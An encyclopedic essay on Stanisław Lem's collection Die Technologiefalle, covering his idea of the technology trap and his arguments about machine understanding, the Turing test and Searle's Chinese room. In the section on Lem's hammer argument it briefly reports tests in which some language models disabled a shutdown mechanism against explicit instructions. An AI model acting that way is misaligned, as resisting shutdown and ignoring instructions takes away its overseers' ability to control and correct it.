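# Stanisław Lem's "Die Technologiefalle": his late essays on technological risk and artificial intelligence

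## The book, its essays and where they came from

Stanisław Lem's *Die Technologiefalle* ("The Technology Trap", 2000) is a German collection of 29 essays on computers, biotechnology, information and machine intelligence. Lem, a Polish novelist and essayist, wrote most of them in the 1990s for a computer magazine. Lem makes two arguments throughout the book. The first is about what he calls the technology trap, in which a technology spreads because it is useful and people discover too late that it does irreversible harm. The second is about what a machine would need before anyone could credit it with understanding.

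### A novelist turns columnist

Lem (1921–2006) grew up in Lwów, then in Poland and now Lviv, Ukraine, and moved to Kraków with his parents after the war. He studied medicine but skipped his final examinations to avoid becoming an army doctor, according to *Stanisław Lem* (2003), a survey of his life and thought by the Warsaw philosopher Paweł Okołowski. His junior post in a Kraków seminar on the study of science, where he worked until 1950, was more important for the later essays. Mieczysław Choynowski, the psychologist who ran the seminar, received new scientific work from the United States. At night, Lem worked through Norbert Wiener's book on cybernetics (the theory of control and communication in animals and machines) and Claude Shannon's information theory with a dictionary.

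Novels such as *Solaris* (1961) then made him famous. By 2003, Okołowski counted more than 28 million copies of his books in 37 languages, nearly seven million of them in Germany. Lem had close ties to Germany. After the Polish government imposed martial law, Siegfried Unseld, the head of the publishing house Suhrkamp, helped him get a one-year fellowship in West Berlin in 1982. Lem then spent five years in Vienna and returned home to Kraków in 1988.

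By then he had more or less given up fiction. Okołowski says he stopped in 1989, the Toruń librarian Bożena Bednarek-Michalska says 1988 in *Bibliografia polska Stanisława Lema*, and Lem himself once said 1987. From 1992 he had regular columns in the weekly *Tygodnik Powszechny* and the monthly *Odra*, and Bednarek-Michalska lists a series for the Polish edition of *PC Magazine* under 1993. Also in 1993, Lem lectured at the Kraków University of Technology on virtual reality and on whether artificial intelligence is possible, two subjects that recur in the book.

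Lem wrote a column for *PC Magazine* but did not own a computer. In a summer 1996 interview on his official website, Lem.pl, he told the journalist Wojciech Orliński that power cuts in his neighbourhood made one impractical, and that he had typed everything on mechanical typewriters since his father bought him an Underwood when he was twelve. He also complained that the Internet was supposed to link universities, but people mostly used it to exchange erotic pictures. He said he had always hoped that the world was moving in the right direction, but had now "lost that hope".

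Lem's knowledge of computing in these years therefore came from reading. Okołowski reports that Lem read almost nothing but recent scientific literature and still did not use the Internet himself in 2003. This is a reason for some caution about his remarks on networks and their users, but it matters much less for his arguments about what understanding is, which do not depend on firsthand experience with computers.

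### The book behind the columns

In much of the column, Lem returned to his *Summa technologiae* (1964), the Summa for short, a long treatise he had written thirty years earlier on where technology might go in the far future. Its title plays on the *Summa Theologica* of Thomas Aquinas, and Lem.pl describes its aim as a secular edifice of knowledge to rival that work. Near the beginning, in a passage that a Polish state education site reprints in *Proroctwa Stanisława Lema*, Lem asks whether people steer technology or technology steers them. He then compares technical development with biological evolution and discusses machines and procedures that did not exist, for which he had to invent names. Lem.pl's *Summa Technologiae* page matches several of these with later terms: "intellectronics" for artificial intelligence, "ariadnology" for what search engines do, and "phantomatics" for virtual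 reality, though Lem meant an artificial experience more convincing than any headset's, one that nobody inside it could tell from real life.

By the 1990s, some of Lem's old speculations were no longer fantasy. *Von der Zufälligkeit des Natürlichen zur Vollkommenheit des Künstlichen* (Florian Mundhenke, 2006), an obituary essay in a German media studies journal, treats *Die Technologiefalle* and two other late books as retrospectives in which Lem could check his speculations against the state of research.

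### From Polish columns to a German book

The Kraków publisher Universitas published the essays as *Tajemnica chińskiego pokoju* ("The Mystery of the Chinese Room"). According to the German imprint, the Polish book appeared in 1995, and the German text follows its second edition of 1996. Okołowski and the Czech philosopher Marek Picha, in *The Gramophone* (2021), an article on Lem and machine thought, both give 1996, presumably because they used the second edition. A further volume of essays from *PC Magazine*, *Bomba megabitowa* ("The Megabit Bomb"), followed in 1999. An extract in *Proroctwa Stanisława Lema* shows that Lem mentions the dispute over the Chinese room there but declines to go into it again, saying he has already written about it. The earlier volume is therefore the better source for his views on the subject.

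Insel Verlag published the German edition in 2000, in a translation by Albrecht Lempp. One essay has a different history. "Brainchips" had already appeared in German in 1995, in the proceedings of a Munich conference on the interface between brain and computer, and Insel used the existing translation by Friedrich Griese, who had also translated the Summa for the same publisher in 1976. The hardback of Lem's *Die Technologiefalle* (2001) was in its third printing within about a year and runs to 318 pages. Suhrkamp issued Lem's book as a paperback in 2002 and as an e-book in 2013, and the paperback reached a fifth printing, on demand, in 2024. (Its author note gives Lem's year of birth as 1926, which is wrong by five years. Mundhenke, for his part, dates the German edition to 1999.)

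The German publisher also changed the title. The Polish title comes from the collection's nineteenth essay, "The Mystery of the Chinese Room", and the German title from the twelfth, "The Technology Trap". The Polish title refers to a debate in the philosophy of mind, and two ideas from that debate come up so often in Lem's essays that they need explaining here.

The first is the Turing test, which the English mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge converses in writing with an unseen partner and tries to work out whether it is a person or a machine. If the judge cannot tell, the machine passes. Turing wanted a public check to replace the vague question of whether machines think. Picha notes that Lem knew Turing's paper from a 1960 Russian translation. In the opening essay, Lem recalls heated debates on the matter in the Soviet Union during the 1960s.

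In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle published the Chinese room argument, an attack on the Turing test. Searle imagines someone who cannot read Chinese, shut in a room with a rulebook that pairs Chinese characters by shape alone. When questions come in, the person looks up which characters to send out, and the answers would satisfy any Chinese reader. Since the person has understood nothing, Searle argues, a computer that also works by rules for symbols could talk flawlessly without understanding anything. Lem rejected the argument, which he came across in *The Mind's I*, an anthology by Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett that includes three pieces of his own.

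The German publisher presented the book as a warning in 2000. The German title means "The Technology Trap", and according to the blurb, Lem's old faith in progress is subdued and he sees a loss of morality in some recent technology. The Polish title describes the whole book better. In his preface to Lem's essays, Jerzy Jarzębski takes the central problem to be whether a machine thinks in a simpler way than a human being or does something else altogether.

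### The preface and the 29 essays

Jarzębski was a natural choice to write that preface, but hardly a neutral one. Academia (2017), a magazine of the Polish Academy of Sciences, introduces him as a critic who specialises in Witold Gombrowicz, Bruno Schulz and Lem. He first read Lem at six, in instalments in a weekly. Magazyn Polskiej Akademii Nauk's *Co widział Stanisław L* (2017), the Polish version of the same interview, credits him with the commentaries to 33 volumes of Lem's collected works. In his preface, "The Reason of Evolution and the Evolution of Reason", he guides readers through the book as an admirer, with some reservations about Lem's growing pessimism. The preface is the only overview of the collection that anyone can read without buying the book.

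Jarzębski connects the essays through three things that fit together badly: the human body, an immensely complex product of evolution; human consciousness, which arises from that body in a way nobody can fully explain; and the machine, which carries out intellectual operations according to a design. He reads most of the essays as dealing with the problems that arise when someone tries to explain one of the three in terms of another or to copy one in another. Some of these problems are philosophical (what consciousness is), some are scientific (whether machines think) and some are engineering problems.

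The table below groups the essays by subject and gives each one's position in the book in brackets. An asterisk marks an essay grouped by its title alone.

| Subject | Essays |
|---|---|
| Mind and machine | Man and Machine (1); Tertium Comparationis* (6); The Computerisation of the Brain* (11); Brainchips (14); The Mystery of the Chinese Room (19); Artificial Non-Intelligence* (21); Artificial Intellect as Experimental Philosophy* (22); Clever Robots* (27) |
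| Information and networks | "Information Barrier?"* (2); Exformation* (4); Information Breeding (8); Languages and Codes* (13); Breeding of Information? (20); Mind and Network* (23); Information about Information* (24); Quantum Computers?* (25) |
| Virtual experience | Phantomatics (3); Phantomatics II (5); Simulation of Culture* (28) |
| Evolution and biotechnology | Viruses of Machines, Animals and Humans* (9); Are We Taking Over the Technology of Life?* (10); The Computing Power of Life* (15); Evolution as a Parallel Computer* (16); A Model of Evolution* (17); Genetic Algorithms* (26); The Computing Power of Life II* (29) |
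| Title essay | The Technology Trap (12) |
| Subject unclear from the title | Heresies (7); Riddles (18) |

There are so many asterisks because little of the book is free to read. Suhrkamp's online sample contains the contents page, Jarzębski's preface and the first two numbered paragraphs of "Man and Machine". For the other essays, readers without the book must rely on scholars who quote or describe them, mostly from the Polish and Czech editions.

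Some of the asterisked essays could easily belong in a different group. "Languages and Codes" may be about the genetic code as much as about computers. Genetic algorithms are a programming technique that imitates natural selection, so that essay could be grouped with those on machines. "Tertium comparationis" is the Latin term for the quality two things must share to be compared. That essay plausibly compares mind and machine, but this is only a guess. The placement of the two essays on information breeding is more certain, because the phrase is Lem's own term for a definite proposal to grow knowledge by an automatic process modelled on evolution, instead of leaving researchers to work it out.

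Only one essay has the trap in its title, while at least a dozen concern minds, machines or the breeding and handling of information. Readers who expect a book about computers may be surprised by how many essays are about living things. Jarzębski's explanation is that Lem had come to admire how natural evolution solves problems, and now regarded chemical processes in watery solutions as an especially effective way of handling information. On this view, engineers still have a lot to learn from cells. Lem's essays on networks came more from irritation. Jarzębski calls the flood of unfiltered information a leading theme of Lem's recent essays, and compares its victims to a robber in Lem's *Cyberiad* (1965) whom a demon buries under an endless supply of true but worthless facts.

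Lem devotes two essays each to three subjects: phantomatics, information breeding and the computing power of life. This is to be expected in a magazine series, where a writer returns to a topic when there is news or when the first piece left something out. The book is therefore not a treatise, and readers who want Lem's settled opinion on one of these subjects have to put it together from pieces written months or years apart.

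### How German readers took it

Frank Schirrmacher, one of the publishers of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, praised the book in that newspaper, and Suhrkamp quotes a few sentences of his praise on the back of the paperback. He found the book very entertaining, not difficult, technical or humourless, and much more than speculation. He joked that Lem has not lived in the future he describes, but that some people do not even live in the present, and that the book is for those who do. Publishers choose such sentences to sell books, so these are evidence of little more than an influential editor's approval.

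The *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* published a review by the media scholar Bernhard Dotzler (2001), *Windelhöschenphantomatik*, on 2 May 2001. The title, roughly "nappy-pants phantomatics", jokingly combines Lem's term for perfect illusion with a word for an infant's underwear. It sounds teasing, but a title alone is weak evidence of the reviewer's verdict.

Mundhenke, writing after Lem's death in 2006, quotes the German edition at length, choosing mostly passages about people. In them, Lem calls the idea that some instrument could improve human nature a sweet and false hope, and he expects the two-edged character of progress to show more drastically than before. Mundhenke concludes that Lem saw the fault less in technology than in the double nature of its users.

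## How a useful technology becomes a trap

Mundhenke concludes that Lem blamed the users of technology more than technology itself. This fits many passages in the late essays, but it fits the definition in the title essay less well. Lem does not mention human nature there. He describes what happens to a whole society when a useful technique spreads, even if most of its users mean well.

Lem defines a technology trap as the effect on society and living conditions when certain technical operations come into general use. At first nobody notices this effect, and society predicts it badly or not at all. Once it has gathered speed, it is irreversible. It turns the supposed benefits into a catastrophe of one or several kinds, which people recognise more and more openly and find harder and harder to stop. This is true even of the powerful decision-makers to whom the trap "owes" its size and harmfulness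 (the sarcastic quotation marks are Lem's). *Lęk przed maszyną i lęk (z) maszyny* (Brzostek 2018), a study of fear of technology in Lem's work, quotes the full definition from the Polish edition (p. 115).

### The definition, clause by clause

For Lem, a technology becomes a trap only when it is generally adopted. One course of penicillin or one networked computer does no harm of the kind he means, so someone who tests the invention in isolation may find nothing wrong with it.

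Lem writes that the harm is *socially* hard to predict, which doesn't rule out a few specialists foreseeing it. The technology can still become a trap if nobody with influence acts on their warnings.

Lem calls the result "irreversible", which is hard to reconcile with the end of the sentence, where people are still trying to stop it. He probably means that nobody can undo the spread of the technology, though people can still slow the damage at a growing cost. He also calls the benefits "supposed", which weakens his own idea, because a trap needs bait and the technologies he discusses all offered something people really wanted.

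Lem does not explain in his definition why powerful people cannot stop a harm they can see, but two of his older works of fiction suggest an answer. Brzostek retells one of them, "The Washing Machine Tragedy", a comic story about two manufacturers competing for customers. One sells a washing machine that embroiders sonnets, and the other responds with one that makes conversation with the family between television programmes. These early improvements are harmless, but later models corrupt their owners' children. In the end the machines give up washing, and some start building an electrified civilisation of their own. Brzostek argues that the profit motive is enough to cause this, without a war or a robot revolt. Either firm would lose its customers if it stopped alone.

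In *Kiksy (w rozwoju) cywilizacji. Stanisław Lem wobec niebezpieczeństw postępu* (2021), Jakub Lichański quotes a more sober version from Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* (1968). Poor societies chase the wealth of rich ones, which convinces the rich that whatever they are doing must be excellent, so they carry on. Political rivalry drives everyone faster. Lem calls this positive feedback, meaning that each side's motives strengthen the other's. On this account, the decision-makers in the definition have power only within a race that none of them controls.

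### Antibiotics

Lem's best example is antibiotics. He writes that disease-causing microbes have gained the upper hand over medicine, because countless strains have mutated and become resistant to more than a hundred known antibiotics.

The process depends on wide use, as the definition requires. An antibiotic kills sensitive bacteria, while any resistant ones survive and multiply. Bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another, even across species. The patient who takes the drug benefits at once, while other people later face a slightly higher chance that it will fail, though the harm from any single prescription is too small to notice.

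Scientists foresaw the problem. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that doses too small to kill microbes would make them resistant to the drug. Doctors and farmers still used antibiotics freely for decades. The case therefore meets the condition about foresight only because that condition includes the word "socially".

The evidence is mixed on whether cutting the use of a drug reverses resistance to it. Finnish doctors cut their use of erythromycin and related drugs in the early 1990s, and Helena Seppälä and colleagues (1997) reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that resistance in a common throat bacterium then fell from 16.5% to 8.6% in four years. British doctors almost stopped prescribing sulphonamides, an older group of drugs, during the same decade, but Virve Enne and colleagues (2001) reported in *The Lancet* that resistance to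 them in the gut bacterium *E. coli* at a London hospital still rose from about 40% to 46%.

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Antimicrobial Resistance Collaborators, 2024) estimates that bacterial resistance to drugs directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, and that resistant infections played some part in 4.71 million. The smaller figure counts deaths that would not have happened if the same infections had responded to drugs. The paper forecasts that it will reach 1.91 million a year by 2050. Since 1990, deaths from resistance have more than halved among children under five and have risen by over 80% among people aged 70 and above.

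These numbers are terrible, but they do not show that microbes have the upper hand. The World Health Organization's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report* (2025) found resistance in about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023. Most people who die of a resistant infection today would probably also have died of it in 1930, before antibiotics, so resistance is reversing part of an enormous gain. Under Lem's definition, a technology becomes a trap only when its benefits turn into a catastrophe, and that has not happened with antibiotics.

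The last clause fits antibiotic resistance well. Almost every government now recognises the danger, and in September 2024, nearly eighty years after Fleming's lecture, the members of the United Nations agreed on a modest target of cutting the deaths associated with resistance by 10% by 2030.

### Reactors, bombers and missiles

Lem's first example in the essay is the release of nuclear energy, whose effects he says build up as "threats in the biosphere". The phrase suggests contamination more than war, and the definition fits contamination reasonably well. It doesn't fit nuclear weapons, because the scientists who built the first bomb knew what it was for. A group of them under James Franck warned of an arms race in June 1945, before anyone had used the bomb.

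Aviation and rocketry raise the same difficulty. Lem writes that aviation became a tool of mass extermination and that spaceflight turned into self-guided intercontinental missiles. But governments saw the danger of bombing from the air before there were aeroplanes. At the Hague conference of 1899 they agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods". Lem also has the history of rockets nearly backwards. German engineers built the V-2, the first rocket to reach space, as a weapon, and the Soviet rocket that launched the first satellite in 1957 was a converted missile.

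These cases also differ from antibiotic resistance in that somebody has to order the bombing of a city, while resistance spreads even if every doctor means well. A treaty against bombing can at least target the people who give the orders. A government trying to slow resistance has to change the habits of millions of patients, doctors and farmers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Lem uses one term for both, which makes the trap sound more universal than his evidence allows.

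In a 1995 newspaper column that Brzostek quotes, Lem writes that every technology is double-edged. If a few spokes break in a carriage wheel, the passengers may land in a ditch, but a comparable fault in a jet will probably kill everyone on board. He is right that a more powerful machine can do more damage when it fails. But a crash is not a trap by his definition, because engineers can learn from it and fix the design.

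### Networks and the flood of information

Lem's last case is the computer network, which he calls in the title essay a field of mass theft, break-ins and abuse, and a drug substitute that intoxicates people without limit or punishment. He expanded on the crime in the follow-up volume, *Bomba megabitowa*. In an essay on that book, *Po wybuchu bomby megabitowej I*, Małgorzata Sugiera (2015) reports that Lem feared the Internet more than antimatter. He argued that fraudsters, speculators and people who break into guarded databases had found a comfortable hiding place there, because a sender could remain anonymous more easily than anywhere else. The network passes on whatever it receives, whether wise or stupid, honest or criminal.

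Sugiera finds this unfair, bordering on superstitious. She points out that letters, telegrams and telephones also let people hide or fake their identity, and that none of them screens messages for quality. She is right that anonymity was not new, but a swindler who writes to a million people by post has to pay for a million stamps, and a burglar has to go to the building. The Internet removed most of these obstacles, and on this point Lem was right to be alarmed.

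Her other objection is stronger. Lem knew only the early Web, and he complained that its users were forming closed islands that linked institutions or professions but never private individuals. Within about fifteen years, platforms for private individuals had become the main source of the dangers that critics of the new media describe. Lem rightly expected harm from the network but misjudged where much of it would come from. Such a mistake is to be expected under his own definition of a trap, since the harm is supposed to be hard to see at the start.

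Lem also complains about unfiltered information, which is a problem even when no one behaves badly. In the preface to Lem's essays, Jarzębski describes stupid and unimportant information growing exponentially into a Himalaya of rubbish. People's capacity to read does not grow with it, so each person can sort a smaller share of the messages every year.

Jarzębski's comparison with the robber in *The Cyberiad*, whom a demon buries under true but useless facts, is more exact than it first appears. The demon watches the random motion of atoms in a little air and writes down only those patterns that happen to spell out true statements. It is therefore already a filter, and a perfect one, because it lets no falsehood through. The robber would need a filter for importance, and importance depends on what a particular reader wants to know. (Jarzębski wonders whether machine intelligence could do this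 sorting, and is sceptical.)

*Die Megabit-Bombe*, the German edition of the follow-up volume, irritated the reviewer Kiontke (2004), who quotes Lem's remark that communication is now everything and reason nothing, and tells him to switch the television off. Kiontke adds that Lem himself chose the Internet and the printed book as media for his ideas. Switching off is good advice for a bored television viewer but not for someone whose work depends on finding the few results that matter, as Lem believed his did. In the preface to Mateusz Nowak's book of conversations, *Zadziwienie i interpretacja, czyli literatury uczymy się ciągle* (2026), Stanisław Bereś, who interviewed Lem at length in the 1980s, recalls that in the early 1990s Lem was in black despair because he could no longer keep up with everything happening in science, which computing had sped up.

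In interviews Lem could be more balanced. In a 1997 conversation recorded at his home, presented in Radio Kraków's *Internet dziedzina zachwytów i zagrożeń*, he called himself a man of the old school and talked about the Internet's enormous possibilities as well as its dangers. Around the turn of the millennium he told the curator Hans-Ulrich Obrist that he had written two critical books about the Internet. Lem is probably not the source of a very popular remark attributed to him, that he had no idea how many idiots there were in the world until he looked at the Internet. Krowoderska.pl's *Stanisław Lem przewidział, co internet zrobi z ludzkim mózgiem* reports that people have searched for its origin for years without success.

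It is doubtful that the flood of information is a trap by Lem's definition. It is clearly growing, and nobody is likely to reverse it. But wasting an hour on it is not a catastrophe, and the networks that carry it have also made things far easier to find.

### Gene technology

There is less evidence for Lem's view of gene technology. The blurb lists it among the subjects he examines severely, and one essay is titled "Are We Taking Over the Technology of Life?". The clearest warning is in the book's preface, in Jarzębski's words. He compares geneticists and the builders of artificial intelligence to sorcerer's apprentices who want unlimited power to design new living things. He says they keep going, despite other people's fears that their discoveries will undermine the moral order, because they can no longer turn back.

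Lem seems to have been calmer about some of this. According to Sugiera, he tried to ease the 1997 panic over the cloning of Dolly the sheep. In January 2000 he gave Nowak an interview that a Polish magazine printed under the title "We Don't Need Cloning", which sounds more dismissive than alarmed. But the subject did disturb him. He told Orliński in an interview on Lem.pl that he had drawn comic skeletons for his *Star Diaries* to make genetics less horrible.

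Gene technology was only beginning to spread in the mid-1990s. By Lem's definition, its harms would have been invisible or very hard to predict at that stage. Anyone who called it a trap then was arguing by analogy with older technologies, and the strength of that argument depends on those cases.

### Collingridge and the ozone layer

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much of the economy depends on it that change is slow and expensive. His example is the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads. Collingridge's account closely resembles Lem's definition, but this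 does not show that Lem had read him.

Collingridge says late change is difficult, whereas Lem says it is impossible or nearly so. The Finnish results on antibiotics fit Collingridge's weaker claim better. Collingridge also recommends choosing technologies that people can easily correct if they turn out badly, and keeping alternatives in reserve. Lem's definition includes no such advice.

The ozone layer is a harder test of Lem's argument. Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as safe gases for refrigerators, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans worldwide. Nobody suspected the harm until 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would break down the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol,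 which has since ended about 99% of the production and use of the chemicals it controls. The World Meteorological Organization (2022), in its *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*, expects the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

Up to 1985 this looks like a trap, but then the powerful decision-makers stopped it. Lem could reply that the harm was reversible and so was never a trap in his sense, and by the letter of the definition he would be right. But if a technology only counts as a trap when nobody manages to stop it, then nobody can identify a trap while there is still time to act, and the definition is useless as a warning.

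The ozone case counts against Lem's broader pessimism. He writes in the title essay that reality contradicts utopian hopes for technology "each time and categorically", and in *Bomba megabitowa* he calls technology the independent variable of our civilisation, which changes everything else and which nothing else controls. Sugiera objects that this leaves no room for prevention. She compares it to the ancient belief in oracles, in which Oedipus can learn his fate but cannot escape it. The Montreal Protocol supports her objection. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. Antibiotics, by contrast, have millions of prescribers and few replacements. How easily a harm can be reversed seems to depend a good deal on such practical matters, some of which governments can influence.

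Jarzębski is more hopeful about recovery than Lem is. In the preface to Lem's essays, he hopes that human biology will tolerate what technology does to it, and that culture, which over long periods behaves like a self-regulating system, will absorb the new inventions and regain its balance. He admits that the essays give no sign of this yet.

### Does the term cover artificial intelligence?

None of the scholars who discuss the trap quotes a passage in which Lem applies the term to artificial intelligence; his readers made that extension. Brzostek includes AI in his own list of technologies that could imperceptibly become instruments of an irreversible disaster. Lichański puts two of Lem's works under the heading of the technological trap: the novel *Golem XIV*, about a superintelligent computer, and "Ananke", a story about a spaceship that crashes because of its computer. He thinks the story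 was tragically confirmed by the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, which he blames on automation and people's trust in it. That crash killed 228 people, but it was an accident of the jet-engine kind, and airlines changed their pilots' training afterwards.

A reader who wants to call AI a trap also has to deal with the clause about foresight. Mateusz Borowski's *Po wybuchu bomby megabitowej II. Nowe czasy* (2015) compares Lem's fear of self-replicating programs with an open letter on AI that the physicist Stephen Hawking and many other scientists signed in 2015. Such public warnings make it hard to say that nobody foresaw the danger. AI could satisfy the clause only as antibiotics did after Fleming's lecture, if warnings existed but too few people acted on them.

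## Whether a machine can understand, and what Lem feared from AI

Lem's views on the dangers of AI depend on what he thought a machine could understand, which he discusses in the first essay, "Man and Machine". The title refers to Julien Offray de La Mettrie, an eighteenth-century French materialist who argued that a human being is a machine. Lem thinks the dispute would end only if someone built a machine equivalent to a human being, so he has to define "equivalent". He can't base the definition on the body, because human organs differ only modestly from those of other mammals. The difference is in the mind, so he turns to Turing's test of conversation.

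### The story and the hammer

Some programs could already hold certain kinds of conversation in the 1990s, but Lem writes that a judge can unmask any of them sooner or later. His method is to tell the unseen partner a story, an anecdote or a joke, and ask the partner to retell it in their own words. A machine will most easily repeat it word for word, which a normal person won't do, because people remember the sense of a story more than its wording. Lem takes this as a sign that they have understood it. He adds that almost nobody had thought of this test, and that he doesn't know why.

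Lem's test no longer distinguishes a machine from a person. Borkowski (2023), in *Sztuczna inteligencja a problem języka i tekstu*, already remarked that ChatGPT seemed to have largely mastered paraphrase. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that in about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked the program to edit, translate or otherwise rework a text they already had. A judge who tried the test today might well get a better retelling from the machine than from the person.

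Lem half expected this. According to Borkowski, he thought programmers had perhaps neglected paraphrase and could still teach it to a machine. Picha adds that Lem describes at some length how a machine could paraphrase by purely formal rules, which ignore what the words mean. This admission damages the test more than ChatGPT does. If formal rules are enough for a good paraphrase, then a good paraphrase doesn't prove understanding, and the test rules out only machines that haven't yet been programmed to paraphrase.

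Lem may have sensed the difficulty, because he moves straight to a different argument. He writes that understanding has several levels and kinds. A dog that sees its owner packing "knows" that a journey is coming, and even a mosquito "knows" what the swatter means. Lem thinks instincts offer the simplest explanation of how these kinds of knowledge differ, and the most extreme instinct is self-preservation. No computer has this instinct, so however well it plays chess, translates scientific texts or diagnoses diseases, it will not try to dodge a hammer. Animals have it because, over billions of years, the creatures that tried neither to eat nor to avoid being eaten died out.

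This was never a very safe prediction about behaviour. Even in the 1990s an engineer could have put a computer on wheels and programmed it to roll away from hammers. Tests since 2025, such as those by the American group Palisade Research, show that some language models will sometimes disable a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even against explicit instructions. But a machine that has to stay switched on to finish its work may resist shutdown without caring whether it survives. Lem's claim was that everything in an animal is built around staying alive, and nobody has built a language model that way.

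The neuroscientist António Damásio similarly thinks that robots would need fragile bodies to have feelings, and that these bodies would have to sense whether their inner state is in balance, according to Wojewoda (2025) in *Projekt Golem XXV*. Wojewoda considers such a body necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

It is less clear that understanding requires any of this. A heavily sedated patient who feels no fear may still follow a story, and self-preservation seems to have little to do with understanding long division. In another essay, "Riddles", Lem allows that impersonal reason is possible. The hammer argument therefore gives some support to the view that a computer would not have a mind like an animal's, but it does not show that a computer cannot understand anything.

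### A gramophone the size of a planet

In the Summa, Lem had already described a machine, the Gramophone, that converses without understanding. It is a record player the size of a planet, or of the universe, with, say, a hundred trillion recorded answers. When someone asks it a question, the sound of the words trips a relay and the machine plays the matching record. The Chinese room, which Searle used against the Turing test sixteen years later, works on much the same principle.

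Lem concluded that the Gramophone would fail the test, and the arithmetic supports him. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of twenty words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even the universe-sized Gramophone would have only about one atom for each record. Nearly all these strings are gibberish, but if only ten words are plausible at each position, 10²⁰ questions remain. With a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) answers, the machine could answer one question in a million.

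More records would not help for long, because the right answer often depends on what the speakers said earlier. Two such questions in a row already make 10⁴⁰ combinations. Picha calls this the conversational explosion. He gives the example of asking why there is no processed cheese on the zero meridian. The machine would need an answer to that, to the same question worded differently, and to any question about its answers.

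Lem's judge does not need luck to expose a machine that reacts only to the sound of the latest question. The judge tells a joke to see whether the conversation partner laughs, then asks it to recall the joke, and finally asks for a summary. Such a machine has to fail at one of these steps.

Picha considers the Gramophone identical to a machine that the American philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. But Block's machine looks up the whole conversation so far, so unlike the Gramophone, it could recall the joke. Block knew that nobody could build it. He argued only that it was possible in principle and would still have no mind, so Lem's point about the number of answers does not count against his argument.

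### The reply to Searle

Lem thought that the Chinese characters in Searle's story mainly confused people, so he replaced them with a sheet of English text. Someone turns the sheet face down and cuts it into differently shaped pieces. Another person can put the pieces together by shape alone, and the text on the other side will then be in order, whether or not that person reads English. Lem concludes that understanding "is not involved in the tests at all".

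Many of Searle's critics reply that the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does, including the rulebook. Lem disagrees with them too, because he thinks that nothing in the room understands and that it was naive to look for understanding there. But his sheet leaves out the puzzling part of Searle's story, which is that the person in the room has to answer questions the writer of the rulebook never saw. The text on the sheet was complete before anyone cut it up, and the pieces fit together in only one way.

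Lem's main reply is stronger. Picha reconstructs it as three linked arguments, which together run as follows:

1. A machine can pass an unrestricted Turing test only if it can cope with the conversational explosion.
2. The Chinese room cannot cope with it.
3. So the Chinese room cannot pass the test.
4. A system that cannot pass the test may not understand.
5. So the Chinese room may not understand.
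6. Strong AI implies nothing about systems that cannot pass the test.
7. So the Chinese room does not refute strong AI.

"Strong AI" is Searle's name for the view he was attacking, that a machine that passed the test would thereby really understand. The conclusion in line 5 is deliberately weak because Lem thought that failing the test proved very little. A cook who cannot answer a question about engines may simply be ignorant of engines, and we would not conclude that the cook has no mind. Line 7 is original because the best-known replies to Searle accept that the room would pass and dispute what follows, while Lem does not accept that it would pass.

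The first of Picha's two objections is that Lem misstates Searle's target. Lem describes strong AI as the hypothesis that a machine would pass the Turing test, but Searle was attacking a claim about what passing would prove. Dębowski confirms this in *Pułapki komputacjonizmu* (2003), a critique of the idea that thinking is computation. He takes the main thesis of strong AI to be that the mind is to the brain as a program is to a computer, and he notes that Searle accepted that computers could *simulate* what a mind does. The error hardly weakens Lem's argument, since line 6 is true of strong AI in Searle's sense.

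Line 2 is a much bigger problem. Lem treats the room as a kind of Gramophone, but a rulebook need not be a list of answers. A table of the products of all pairs of twenty-digit numbers would have about 10⁴⁰ entries, yet the rules for long multiplication fit on a page. Searle's rulebook can be any computer program. Dębowski reports that, for Searle, more memory, a larger program, faster processing or many parallel processors would not affect the argument. So if the room cannot cope, no digital computer can.

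Lem did not believe that. In the Summa he imagines a designer who improves the Gramophone each time it fails, until it can deduce, compare and summarise, and finally passes the test. Searle could print out the finished program and give it to the person in the Chinese room.

Picha's second objection is that Lem never explains how the improved machine gets from handling sounds to handling meanings. At some point the designer simply builds in the ability to grasp what differently worded statements have in common, which Picha compares to waving a magic wand. Picha thinks the reply to Searle doesn't depend on this step. He is right as long as the room would fail the test, but if it would pass, Lem has to explain where the understanding comes from, which he can't do.

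### Five minutes with a language model

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) ran a version of the test with 284 students and online workers. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games, more often than they chose the actual person. They chose Meta's Llama-3.1-405B in 56%, which is not clearly different from chance. Both models had instructions to play a particular kind of person, and without them judges chose GPT-4.5 in only 36% of games. They chose ELIZA, a 1960s program that works with stock phrases and is the nearest thing in the experiment to a Gramophone, in 23%.

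Lem could have objected, because his judge has no time limit and can ask about anything. He wrote that a test confined to a short nursery rhyme had "no analogy with the Turing test". An expert with a whole day might still recognize today's models as machines, even though they are much better than those two. But telling a joke and asking for a summary takes less than five minutes, and language models can do what Lem's judge asks. They calculate each piece of text from the text before it, so they have no stock of recorded answers to run out of.

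A person could in principle do the same calculation by hand. Llama-3.1-405B consists of 405 billion numbers, and it does roughly two arithmetical operations per number for each word or part of a word it produces. Someone in Searle's room who did one operation a second would take more than 25,000 years to produce each one, but the answers would be as good as the computer's. Lem was therefore right that a machine with stored answers would fail, but almost certainly wrong that the Chinese room would. His reply to Searle fails because it depends on the second claim.

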